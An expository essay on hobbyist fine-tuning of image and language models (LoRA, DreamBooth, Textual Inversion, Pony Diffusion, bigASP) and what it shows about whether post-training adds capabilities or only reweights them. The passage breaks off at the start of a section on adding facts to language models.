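# What amateur fine-tuning communities reveal about the limits of post-training

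## Pretraining, fine-tuning and the difference between adding and reweighting

Fine-tuning further trains a neural network that has already learned from a much larger body of data. It requires access to the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A model is called open-weight if its developer publishes them. In August 2022, the research group CompVis and the companies Runway and Stability AI released an open-weight image generator, Stable Diffusion. Very large numbers of hobbyists have since fine-tuned it and its successors. They began with characters and drawing styles, and many now also fine-tune language models to change how they write, what they refuse and what characters they play.

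AI companies also use fine-tuning, both to turn a text predictor into an assistant and to try to give that assistant values. Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning can add to a model and how much it only selects from what the model learned during pretraining. Hobbyists' work is relevant to this dispute because they have tried so many things in public and at low cost, though seldom with experimental controls.

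### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a language model learns to predict a very large body of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, while an image model learns to generate images from captions. Some developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage with the same kind of objective on documents they have selected. Post-training includes all the later steps that turn the model into a product. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on examples of the desired output. In preference training, it trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other; direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and an algorithm updates the model based on their scores.

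Strictly speaking, a base model has been pretrained but not post-trained. Image hobbyists use the term for whatever released model they start from.

Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, contrasts pretraining on tens of trillions of tokens with post-training data of perhaps a gigabit or a megabit. This difference in size alone does little to show that knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, a claim known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, because even a small post-training dataset can contain facts that the pretraining data lacks.

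### The hobbyists and their numbers

Few hobbyists train a whole model. Most train an adapter, a small file of added weights that works only on top of a base model, and share it on Civitai or Hugging Face. Civitai, which opened in late 2022, specialises in image generation, while Hugging Face hosts models of every kind. People want adapters for specific results. CTPwiki's *LoRA* explains that a general image model copes with many styles but may fall short on a particular genre of manga, a film-noir look, an exact hand position or legible lettering. CTPwiki describes Civitai's users as anime fans, computer enthusiasts or both, who publish custom models alongside detailed tutorials.

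*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 221,304 adapters and 9,948 checkpoints on Civitai as of 19 January 2025. Checkpoints are the site's word for complete models that generate images on their own. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson, 2024), using statistics from May 2025, reports more than 225,000 adapters on the site, 97% of which used one method, LoRA.

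Many more adapters exist than their makers publish. Civitai's transparency report for 2024 says that users trained 445,600 LoRAs on its site that year, bringing in $300,600, or about 67 cents each. RunPod, which rents Civitai the graphics processors, quotes an unnamed Civitai engineer in an undated promotional article as giving a figure of 868,069 LoRAs for the previous month alone, nearly twice Civitai's total for all of 2024. That month may have come later, after a boom, or the two figures may count different things. Either way, a vendor's anecdote is weaker evidence than the operator's annual account. Training activity has continued since then, and Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) list new training engines and newly supported models in the week to 20 November 2026.

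*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced 2.2 billion model downloads on Hugging Face and found that the share of downloads going to companies' models fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share going to unaffiliated users' models rose from 17% to 39%. The paper connects the shift with Stable Diffusion and with LoRA, which lowered the cost of taking part. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than two million public models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) arranged 1.86 million models on the site into family trees. The model with the most direct descendants was FLUX.1-dev, an image model from Black Forest Labs. Nearly all descendants of that company's models are adapters (37,779 of 38,823), according to an undated table, *hf derivatives monthly*. The same table lists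 13,225 adapters among the 38,818 descendants of Meta's language models, so full fine-tunes and other conversions make up a larger share there.

What one can learn from this population is limited by its subject matter and its documentation. Wagner and Cetinic found the tag "anime" on roughly 30% of Civitai's models, and they estimate that about 15% of its adapters are meant to reproduce a real person. The share of images that the site rates above its safest level, a category that begins with revealing clothing, rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Civitai therefore provides plenty of evidence about faces, bodies and styles but much less about, for instance, reasoning. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's descriptive page is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derived models have a page with automatically generated text. Researchers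 can often get the finished file without the training data or settings.

### How a LoRA works

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft introduced for language models in 2021, leaves W frozen and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The user picks r, which is called the rank. Liu and colleagues report that ranks on Civitai range from 2 to 384, with 16 and 32 the most common. The constant α scales the correction, and dividing α by r keeps the best learning rate (the size of each training step) about the same at every rank.

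Training begins with small random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the first step starts from exactly the base model. At each step the program runs the network with W′ in place of W, measures the error, and adjusts only A and B. At the end, the user saves the pair of matrices for each adapted layer. Anyone with the same base model can load these matrices on top of it, adjust their strength, or remove them.

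A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B hold 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the original. For each input, A condenses 4,096 numbers into 16, and B expands those 16 into a correction of 4,096. Everything the adapter contributes at that layer passes through those 16 numbers, which also limits how much new information an adapter can store. Liu and colleagues' rank-16 LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the most popular base on Civitai, each held 5,984,256 numbers across the whole model, or about 12 megabytes at two bytes per number.

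A LoRA's small size also reduces the memory needed to train it, because a training program stores several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model. Training a LoRA takes only slightly more than running the model. A good home graphics card is often enough, and people without one rent one by the hour. Free software handles the mathematics. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) lists the libraries PEFT and diffusers for language and image models, and Unsloth and bitsandbytes for further reducing time and memory.

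The adapter holds the entire change in a separate file, which makes the change easier to study than in full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues trained 30 LoRAs for each of 140 artists, each LoRA on 15 of that artist's paintings, and then compared the files without generating any pictures. LoRAs for the same artist clustered together, although their training images overlapped by only 37% on average. The files evidently recorded something about the artist's style as well as the particular paintings.

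LoRA is a fair stand-in for the full fine-tuning that companies can afford when the question is what modest amounts of data can teach. Thinking Machines Lab compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen language models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate separately in each condition. On small and medium instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. It fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity, and in some settings when each training step used a large batch of examples. The experiments measured performance on the trained task and similar problems, so they do not show that the two methods damage other abilities equally or generalize equally broadly.

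An adapter can be published even if its training achieved nothing. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked 80 randomly sampled public adapters, of which six passed for the base model under test. Of the adapters that would load, 66% were made for a different base model and may work well on it. A further 18% had near-zero norms. If BA is close to zero, W′ is close to W, so these adapters barely change the base model. Researchers who want to reuse public adapters have to filter them heavily. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRAs, but for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, the language model with the most LoRAs at the time, only 958 remained after filtering for licence, file format, task type and broken values.

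### Reweighting as a formula

The formula for W′ describes the change to the weights, but whether that change adds anything depends on the model's outputs. Reinforcement learning offers a case where the effect on outputs can be described exactly.

Training for reward alone tends to drive a model towards whatever scores well, including text that no reader would want. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the outputs y of the new model, where p is the new probability and p₀ the old one. A constant β sets its price. Training then seeks the highest value of average reward minus β times the divergence, and the solution is

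p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for output y (unrelated to the rank r), and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective equals β log Z, which training cannot change, minus β times the divergence between p and the distribution just given. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best p is that distribution.

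The optimum multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the wanted output has a reward of 1, everything else has a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. The wanted output's factor is exp(10), about 22,026, and the factor for everything else is 1. If the base model produced the wanted output one time in a thousand, its weight is now 22.0 against 0.999 for everything else, which gives it a probability of about 96%. If its base probability was one in a billion, its weight is 0.000022 against about 1, so its probability is about 0.002% and it still almost never appears.

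The penalty explains the gap. Making an output certain incurs a penalty of β times the logarithm of 1/p₀, which is 0.69 for the first output and 2.07 for the second. The reward is 1, which exceeds the first penalty but not the second.

Pure reweighting only changes how likely the model is to produce outputs it could already produce. Instilling gives the model a concept, skill or value that it did not already represent or could not already express.

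### Why "it was already there" is too easy

The problem with the two definitions is the word "could". The formula's one hard limit is that an output with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward. But a language model computes the probability of each next token with a function that never returns exactly zero, and the probability of a text is the product of those numbers, so every model gives every string some probability. Even an untrained network with random weights, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and roughly equal odds for each gives any particular 20-token sentence a probability of about one in 10¹⁰⁰. If that means the network "could" already produce the sentence, then pretraining adds nothing either, and the distinction is useless.

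The formula also has no natural cut-off. With the same base model, halving β to 0.05 weakens the penalty for departing from that model and raises the probability of the one-in-a-billion output from 0.002% to about 33%.

Reinforcement learning also has a practical limit that is harder to get around. It can reward only what the model produces. In one mathematics experiment, Thinking Machines Lab drew 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, or about 320,000 in all. A behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand per answer would appear about 320 times in such a run, while one with a probability of one in a billion would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of appearing at all. Training can sometimes reach a rare behaviour in stages, if rewarding partial success makes each next step more likely. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't need the model to produce the behaviour first, because the trainer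 supplies the text and raises its probability directly, however unlikely it was beforehand.

Base probability also depends on the prompt. A base model given a bare question may continue with more questions, as a list on a web page would, but answer properly when the prompt includes a few worked examples. A low rate under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing. In practice, "could already produce" should mean that the base model does it at a noticeable rate under some reasonable prompt, within a feasible number of attempts.

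Some cases will be borderline even on this reading, so it is more useful to measure how much data and weight change a result requires, what it damages, and how well it generalizes beyond the training examples. An image LoRA can pick up a style from as few as 10 to 20 pictures, which suggests that the base model already had most of what the style requires, such as line, shading and anatomy, and mainly lacked the combination. It does not prove this, because something new can also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. If a result takes a great deal of data, damages other abilities and disappears when the prompt is reworded, the trainer probably had little to build on.

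### What would count as a new value

A value here means a disposition to favour some outcomes or principles over others across many different situations. This breadth distinguishes a change in values from other changes that look similar in a short test.

Fine-tuning a language model on conversations about the welfare of farm animals could give it a new tone, a new rule or a new value. With only a new tone, the model may write about animals more tenderly but still recommend exactly what it did before. A rule would tie an action to a recognisable cue, such as adding a remark about suffering whenever a user asks for a meat recipe, and would lapse without that cue. A value would also affect responses in situations unlike the training examples. Asked to compare egg suppliers on price, the model would mention how they house their hens, and when planning a road it would count the loss of habitat,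 in French as readily as in English. It would also give something up for the animals' sake, such as a little convenience or the user's approval, and the amount would be roughly consistent from one case to the next. A long enough list of rules can produce the same behaviour as a value on any test the list covers, so distinguishing the two requires cases that nobody trained on.

The value is new as well only if the base model lacked it, which is a much harder condition to meet. Pretraining text includes the words of vegetarians, butchers, vets and campaigners, so a base model can probably already portray a speaker who cares about animals. Fine-tuning that makes this speaker the default is still reweighting, even though it may greatly change the model's behavior, with consequences for its users. A value would count as instilled only if no reasonable prompt could bring it out of the base model.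 The cleanest test would use a principle that no one has written down, but the experimenter would still have to rule out that the model had assembled it from principles in its pretraining text.

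## Adding a subject, a style or a whole domain to an image model

It is easier to tell whether fine-tuning has added an object, such as a particular teapot, than whether it has added a value, because anyone can compare the model's teapot with a photograph of the real one. Hobbyists typically teach an image model one character, object or drawing style from about 20 pictures. A few have trained on millions of images to add a whole domain that the model handled badly or not at all.

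Stable Diffusion and its successors are diffusion models. During training, a program mixes random noise into a captioned image, and the network learns to predict that noise by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and the actual noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. A lookup table replaces each token in the prompt with a list of numbers, its embedding, and a text encoder turns the embeddings into a signal that steers the denoising network. A hobbyist can therefore change a word's embedding, the denoising network, or both.

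### What Textual Inversion, DreamBooth and LoRA change

Textual Inversion adds one invented word to a model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, leaving all the model's weights unchanged. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) started with the embedding of a rough description, such as "cat". They then adjusted it to reduce the usual training error on three to five pictures of the object, paired with stock captions like "a photo of S*", where S* is the new word. One object took 5,000 steps, or about two hours on two graphics processors. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 an embedding has 768 numbers, compared with nearly six million in a rank-16 LoRA.

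Textual Inversion also works as a test of the base model, because it leaves the text encoder and the denoising network unchanged. The base model would have drawn the same pictures if someone had given it the 768 numbers that represent the new word. The method therefore can't extend the model's range, and a success shows that the model could already draw the object. A failure is harder to interpret, since one embedding may be too small to specify the object, or training may not have found the right one.

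The successes show that a model can draw things that typed prompts don't bring out. Gal and colleagues asked people to describe each object well enough for an artist to recreate it, in up to 12 words or up to 30. Pictures generated from these descriptions looked less like the objects than pictures generated from the learned word, and the descriptions were harder to combine with new settings. Someone who had tried only typed prompts would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't draw these objects. A learned embedding is a reasonable prompt only in a loose sense, though, because nobody can type one.

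The likeness is often approximate. Gal and colleagues report that the method may miss precise shapes and capture only the general character of an object, which matters less for an artistic style. Their automatic similarity score is not very sensitive to shape, so it makes the results look better than they are. They also found that embeddings close to those of real words combined well with the rest of a prompt but lost detail, while more distant ones gave a better likeness but were harder to edit. *Compositional Inversion for Stable Diffusion Models* (2023) traces a related failure to learned embeddings that lie outside the region of ordinary words. When prompts combined a learned object with butterflies, a street or a spaceship, those additions were missing from the images. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues note in *Navigating Text-To-Image Customization* (2023) that such methods often struggle with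 concepts outside the base model's domain, as one would expect, since they can only refer to what the model can already produce.

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the whole drawing network. It also used three to five pictures per subject, each captioned "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token and "dog" is the subject's class. The researchers tested 30 subjects with 25 prompts each. Their preferred measure of likeness compares image features in generated and real pictures. On Stable Diffusion, DreamBooth scored 0.668 and Textual Inversion 0.569, while real pictures of the same subject scored 0.774 against one another. In a user study, DreamBooth gave the better likeness in 68% of comparisons and Textual Inversion in 22%. DreamBooth's developers ran these tests, using the published settings for Textual Inversion. The gap may partly come from detail that the frozen model couldn't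 supply, and may partly reflect only how little one embedding can specify.

Even so, most of a DreamBooth picture comes from pretraining. After training on four photographs of a cat from the front, the model drew the same cat from behind, below and above, taking its markings from the photographs and nearly everything else from pretraining. Ruiz and colleagues also varied the class noun for five subjects. Likeness to the subject was 0.744 with the correct noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. When they called a backpack a "can", some of the backpacks came out cylindrical.

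LoRA lies between the two methods because it leaves the original weights frozen but adds a small correction that can change what the model draws. According to Yeh and colleagues, Simo Ryu adapted it from language models to Stable Diffusion in 2022.

### Language drift and its price

Training the weights on "a [V] dog" also trains them on "dog". After enough steps, the model draws the hobbyist's own dog when asked for any dog. Ruiz and colleagues call this language drift, after a similar problem in language models, which lose some of their general knowledge of the language when trained on a narrow task. Textual Inversion avoids the problem because it doesn't change the weights or the embeddings of existing words.

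DreamBooth's remedy is a second term in the training error, the prior-preservation loss:

error = (error on the subject's photographs, captioned "a [V] dog") + λ · (error on ordinary dogs, captioned "a dog")

Before training, the hobbyist has the unmodified model generate about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs from the prompt "a dog", then mixes them with the photographs for training. The constant λ sets the weight of the generated pictures in the loss, and Ruiz and colleagues set it to 1. The first term teaches the model to produce the subject when prompted with "a [V] dog", while the second helps it keep producing ordinary dogs when prompted with "a dog".

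They tested the remedy on 15 subjects by measuring how closely random members of the class resembled the trained subject. The score fell from 0.664 without the second term to 0.493 with it, so other dogs stayed more distinct from the trained one. Images of the subject itself became slightly less faithful, with their likeness score falling from 0.712 to 0.684. *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024) reports two further drawbacks, the time needed to generate 1,000 pictures and, on some datasets, a visible loss of quality in ordinary members of the class. The second term also protects only the class it names, so training on a dog can still change how the model draws cats or kitchens.

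### Making a LoRA from 20 pictures

A hobbyist making a LoRA of a cartoon character starts by choosing pictures with varied poses, clothes, distances, lighting and backgrounds, so that her face and build are the main things the pictures have in common. If she stands in front of the same brick wall in all 20, the training error gives the model no basis for separating her from the wall.

Captions serve the same purpose. Yeh and colleagues ran their training images through an automatic tagger, deleted the tags that described the concept itself, and put the trigger word in front of the rest. A caption might then read "[V], sitting, red coat, forest". The existing words account for the pose, the coat and the trees, so the trigger word comes to represent the character's permanent features. If the coat is part of the character, the hobbyist leaves it out of the caption so that the trigger word represents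 it too. Yeh and colleagues say that uninformative captions such as "a photo of [V]", which are common in research papers, can give poor results.

The trigger word should have as little meaning as possible to the model before training. Ruiz and colleagues found that ordinary words such as "special" work badly because training first has to detach them from their old meaning. A random string such as "xxy5syt00" is little better, since the tokenizer may split it into single letters that already have strong associations. They instead used sequences of one to three rare tokens from the model's vocabulary.

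For LoRA, Yeh and colleagues used rank 8 and an α of 4 by default, and tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.001. Their rates for full fine-tuning were about 200 times lower. The learning rate has a large effect on the result. When *Preserve and Personalize* (2025) reran DreamBooth at a rate of 0.000002 instead of the usual 0.000005, the score for following the prompt rose from 0.279 to 0.310, and one score for likeness fell from 0.603 to 0.571.

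SeaArt's *SDXL LoRA Setting Introduction* recommends that beginners show each picture 10 times per epoch, or training cycle, for 10 epochs. With 20 pictures, that makes 2,000 showings. No formula gives the right moment to stop, so hobbyists save several checkpoints during training and compare pictures made from each. (Hobbyists use "checkpoint" loosely. *Yet Another /hbg/ Training Rentry* defines it both as "the thing you load in your UI" and as a snapshot of the weights saved during training.) They learn much of this by eye. *A Fresh Approach*, a guide to LoRA training, admits that its writer is unsure of the jargon and tells readers they will have to experience a "fried" text encoder for themselves.

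An overtrained model is easy to recognise because it repeats the poses and camera angles of the training pictures whatever the prompt asks for. The backgrounds of those pictures also reappear with the subject, especially when a prompt resembles the original setting. Ruiz and colleagues also saw the reverse, a backpack that changed colour with its surroundings. In the worst case the model loses the variety within the whole class, so that every woman in a crowd has the character's face. Using an earlier checkpoint or training on more varied pictures may help. With a LoRA, the user can also turn down the strength of the finished file.

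### The LyCORIS study

Most of this advice comes from trial and error, but Yeh and colleagues tested part of it systematically. Their study came out of the hobbyist community together with LyCORIS, a free library of LoRA variants that works with the usual hobbyist software. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,706 images of anime characters, film characters, scenes, stuffed toys and styles. Each scene or toy had 4 to 12 images, and each class in the other categories had 45 to 200.

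Yeh and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and two variants, LoHa and LoKr, which build the correction from other kinds of matrix product. LoHa multiplies two low-rank corrections entry by entry. At the study's default settings, it has about as many parameters as a rank-8 LoRA, but its correction can reach rank 16. The researchers changed one setting at a time, which gave 26 configurations. They trained each with three random seeds and saved three checkpoints per run, 234 in all. They generated 14,900 pictures from each checkpoint, for a total of about 3.5 million.

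The study automatically scored these pictures for likeness to the training images, agreement with the prompt, variety under a single prompt, and preservation of the base model. To measure preservation, it prompted the base and tuned models for a picture in a particular style and measured how much the two results differed in style.

More training generally improved likeness and worsened the other three. Raising the learning rate had much the same effect, and so did giving the adapter more parameters. Restricting training to the attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another and to the prompt, worked in the opposite direction. Likeness fell substantially and the other scores improved, but in one example the model never learned a character's uniform. The study's tentative ranking of the methods, with 5 as the best, is as follows:

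| | LoRA | LoHa | LoKr | Full fine-tuning, higher rate | Full fine-tuning, lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Control by prompt | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Variety | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Full fine-tuning placed both first and last for likeness, depending only on the learning rate. How aggressively a hobbyist trains the model evidently matters at least as much as which method they choose. The mathematical rank of the correction is also a poor guide, since LoHa can reach a higher rank than LoRA but scored lower on likeness. The study found no consistent order among the methods for preserving the base model's style.

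The pattern has exceptions. The scenes and toys had so few images that even their likeness got worse after 30 or 50 epochs, and a few models overfitted at first and then generalized better with more training. Yeh and colleagues also warn that the automatic measures can be unreliable. More importantly here, they used no prompts without a trigger word, so their scores measure how well a new concept mixes with old ones but don't directly measure language drift.

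### What users lost in Stable Diffusion 2.0

In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, and users soon complained that it could no longer draw nudity or celebrities, or imitate well-known artists. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* attributes these losses to two separate changes.

Stability AI had filtered sexual images out of the training data. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, said that an open model should not contain both children and sexual content, because users could combine them. The other change was to the text encoder. Earlier versions used one from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on undisclosed data to match images with text. Version 2.0 used an open equivalent trained on data from LAION, an organisation that publishes image datasets. Adding the popular phrase "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a prompt no longer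 produced pictures like the game artist's. Many users assumed that the company had removed artists' work. Mostaque denied this and blamed the encoder: "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not."

If his account is right, the filter removed training images, and the new encoder made names less effective in prompts. The denoising network could still have learned Rutkowski's style even though his name no longer produced it. A new word learned by Textual Inversion might then be enough to restore the style, but it would do much less for anatomy that the network had hardly seen. The release doesn't allow a clean test of this because Stability AI made both changes at once.

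Mostaque recommended fine-tuning for both losses. He said that adding content to a model is much easier than removing it, and compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base for the community to top with DreamBooth. Some users preferred a base model of their own, and a group called Unstable Diffusion planned a Kickstarter campaign to pay for models without restrictions. Most hobbyists seem to have moved on to other models instead of repairing 2.0. The older Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular base on Civitai years later, and the largest community projects chose SDXL, a bigger model that Stability AI released in 2023. People choose a base for many reasons, including speed and the number of existing adapters, so their choice doesn't prove that 2.0 couldn't be repaired.

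### Pony Diffusion and bigASP

Pony Diffusion V6 is a fine-tune of SDXL for drawing ponies, animal characters, cartoons and anime. Its developer, who goes by AstraliteHeart, selected 2.6 million training images from about 10 million. PurpleSmartAI's *Pony Diffusion V6*, the maker's own page, describes a roughly even mix of anime, cartoon, furry and pony pictures, and of safe, questionable and explicit ones. About half the images had detailed captions in ordinary sentences as well as tags. The page says the model recognises many popular and obscure characters. This is the maker's claim, not the result of a controlled comparison with SDXL. However, the rival developer behind bigASP also credits Pony with a far wider range of concepts and styles than his own photographic model, and with fewer malformed bodies.

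AstraliteHeart removed artists' names from the captions but kept the pictures, so users could draw on many styles but had no word for choosing a particular one. AstraliteHeart acknowledges in *Towards Pony Diffusion V7* that this put the model at a disadvantage, and a collection of style LoRAs by another user became extremely popular. Small adapters added to a large fine-tune restored control over style, much as Mostaque had imagined for 2.0.

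Pony also popularised score tags. AstraliteHeart rated images for quality and put the rating in the caption, so that a user could ask for the best by typing "score_9". Because of a mistake in training, V6 needs a whole string of these tags, "score_9, score_8_up, score_7_up" and so on, for the full effect, and the first tag alone has a much weaker one. AstraliteHeart noticed too late to correct it. Training had tied good drawing to a particular sequence of labels, which is little evidence of whether the model had any general notion of quality.

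bigASP is a series of photographic models by a single hobbyist, who has published unusually complete accounts of the work. The first version trained on 30 million samples, a figure that counts an image again each time it is shown. The second used 6.7 million different images and 40 million samples, or about six showings of each. According to *The Gory Details of Finetuning SDXL for 40M samples*, the run took just under six days on eight H100 processors and cost about $3,600.

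The first version had trained mainly on adult photographs, and it couldn't draw an ice cream cone. SDXL, its base model, can, so the ability was evidently lost in fine-tuning. For the second version, the developer added two million ordinary photographs, which restored a wide range of everyday subjects and improved the backgrounds and lighting of the adult pictures. The developer also added a small amount of classical art and some images resembling film stills, but the model learned neither well.

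Version 2.5 was larger again, with 13 million images, 150 million samples and 32 processors. *The Gory Details of Finetuning SDXL and Wasting $16k* reports a cost of $16,000, including about $6,000 lost to failed attempts. The developer also replaced the training objective. SDXL had learned to predict noise, but a trace of the original image remained even at its highest noise setting, so it had never trained on the pure noise from which generation starts. He argues that this causes many malformed bodies and keeps the average brightness of every picture near a middle grey, so users can't make a truly dark night scene. Under the new objective, called flow matching, the highest setting is pure noise and the network predicts the difference between noise and image. Version 2.5 could make much darker and brighter pictures than SDXL.

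If the developer's account of SDXL is correct, no prompt would have produced those pictures from the base model, so this is one of the clearest cases of fine-tuning adding something a model could not previously express. SDXL had presumably learned what night looks like from the many night photographs in its training data, and fine-tuning removed a fault in the procedure that had kept this knowledge out of the finished picture.

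The same run failed at anime, which sounds like an easier task. The developer had added anime pictures, hoping for one model that could handle both photographs and drawings. They seemed to make the photographs more inventive, but the anime was very poor, and at the time he wasn't sure why. The model also sometimes drew in a non-photographic style when a prompt asked for a photograph. He suspects that freezing the text encoders, which he did to keep the training stable, made this worse. Wording easily confused the model too, and a prompt for "beads of sweat" produced glass beads.

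Hobbyists call all these projects fine-tunes because they start from someone else's weights, but Pony and bigASP otherwise have little in common with a LoRA made from 20 pictures. They were trained on a broad selection of millions of captioned images, with the same kind of task as in the base model's pretraining. For a language model, that would be midtraining. The runs were still small compared with pretraining. The dataset behind the original Stable Diffusion held five billion images, about 750 times as many as bigASP's second version used. Pony and bigASP show that one person with a few thousand dollars can afford to continue pretraining. They aren't evidence that a brief round of post-training can add a domain.

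### How many examples a concept needs

*bigASP 3.0 Progress Update (and 2.6)* reports that version 2.5 did not learn anime concepts with fewer than 5,000 examples. That number is surprisingly high, given that a character LoRA uses 20 pictures. Each image in the run was shown about 11 or 12 times, so 5,000 examples meant more than 55,000 showings, compared with 2,000 in SeaArt's recipe.

Dilution explains some of the difference. Every step of a LoRA run trains the model on the new character, and the hobbyist will accept some damage to other subjects. In bigASP, 5,000 pictures were only one in every 2,600 training images, and the model had to learn from the rest too. The developer blames much of the problem on his captions. His software dropped tags at random to prepare the model for short prompts, so a rare concept's name was often missing from the captions of its pictures. He has since changed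 the software to almost always keep rare tags.

Research on pretraining suggests that dilution can't be the only cause. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024) studied three models and two pretraining datasets, and estimates that a model begins to imitate a face or art style recognisably after training on 200 to 600 images of that face or in that style. The concepts were more diluted than in bigASP's much smaller dataset, yet a few hundred examples were enough. One likely difference is that a famous painter's name already has a distinctive embedding to which a style can attach, while a frozen text encoder may encode almost no meaning for an obscure anime tag. The estimate comes from comparing concepts within finished models, because training a new model for every possible count would cost too much. It may therefore also reflect other differences between famous and obscure people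 or painters, besides the number of images.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, asked a broader question. They took 4,029 concepts from standard tests, counted how often each appeared in five pretraining datasets, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Ten were CLIP models, which match images with texts, and 24 were image generators, including several versions of Stable Diffusion. They counted a concept only when it appeared in both the picture and its caption. Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count n:

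performance ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

Going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds b to the score. Adding another b takes 9,000 more examples, and a third b takes 90,000 more. Most concepts are rare in web data, so a pretrained model will handle most of them poorly.

Udandarao and colleagues checked whether CLIP models do well on frequent concepts only because the training data contain near-copies of the test images. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a dataset of 200 million and retrained, and frequency still predicted performance. The evidence on image generators is weaker because it relies on the frequencies in one dataset and largely on automatic scores for beauty and agreement with the prompt. Neither score measures whether a rare object has the right shape.

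A gradual rise is compatible with a threshold of a few hundred images, because average quality can improve smoothly while a face becomes recognisable only past a certain point. The curve suggests checking how common a concept was in pretraining when judging a fine-tune. If it was common, a LoRA that draws it well has probably just made it easier to call up. If it was rare, the LoRA's training images probably contributed more, though the model will still have built the new subject from common parts such as faces, fabric and fur.

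### Training on the image models of 2025 and 2026

Newer image models produce better images than SDXL, but they are harder for hobbyists to retrain in full. When bigASP's developer looked for a new base, he thought FLUX.1 was excellent but responded poorly to fine-tuning, and Qwen-Image was too large for most users to run. He tried Wan 2.2, a video model with five billion parameters. Its weights took up 20 gigabytes, and the extra values stored for training took up another 60. Training also needed working memory, which pushed the total beyond the capacity of a 96-gigabyte GPU. He trained a rank-128 LoRA-type adapter instead, and a small trial of one million samples still took about 38 hours on two GPUs.

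He eventually chose FLUX.2 Klein, a nine-billion-parameter model from Black Forest Labs. Other hobbyists have fully fine-tuned the same model. ComfyUI Wiki's *Flux2-Klein-9B-True-V2* (2026) describes one version, which the developer wikeeyang released in July 2026 and which had more than 187,000 downloads. Its advertised gains are in realism, texture and following the prompt, so it mainly improves what the base model already did.

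bigASP 3 is more ambitious and less finished. The page for *In-development models for bigASP 3* warns that the early checkpoints generally aren't usable as they are and still need reinforcement learning. In a discussion opened by bbbla, *Recurring bigasp flesh monstrosities*, a user praises the model's inventiveness but asks why it still produces the mangled bodies familiar from the SDXL versions, if less often. The developer had once suspected that SDXL itself was at fault. The return of the problem on a different base counts against that as a full explanation, and he now thinks that any model trained to draw everything will sometimes start on a picture it can't finish.

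He thinks LoRAs and most medium-sized fine-tunes avoid such failures by training on a narrow set of carefully chosen pictures, but then repeat the same face, poses and compositions. He expects reinforcement learning to do better because it works on the model's own pictures and can steer it away from the kinds of pictures that go wrong. He says reinforcement learning would also make the model less varied, and he has released the version without it for anyone who prefers more variety.

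## Adding facts to a language model

Hobbyists who fine-tune language models often repeat the rule of thumb that fine-tuning is for style and retrieval is for facts. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for passages that bear on the user's question and adds them to the prompt, so the model doesn't need to have learned them. A guide in OpenAI's Cookbook gives similar advice, comparing fine-tuning to studying for an exam a week away and text in the prompt to taking the exam with open notes. Others dispute the rule. The documentation for Unsloth, a free training library, says that fine-tuning can teach a model new knowledge. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) points out that retrieval needs an external source of knowledge, slows answers down and can distract a model with closely related but irrelevant passages.

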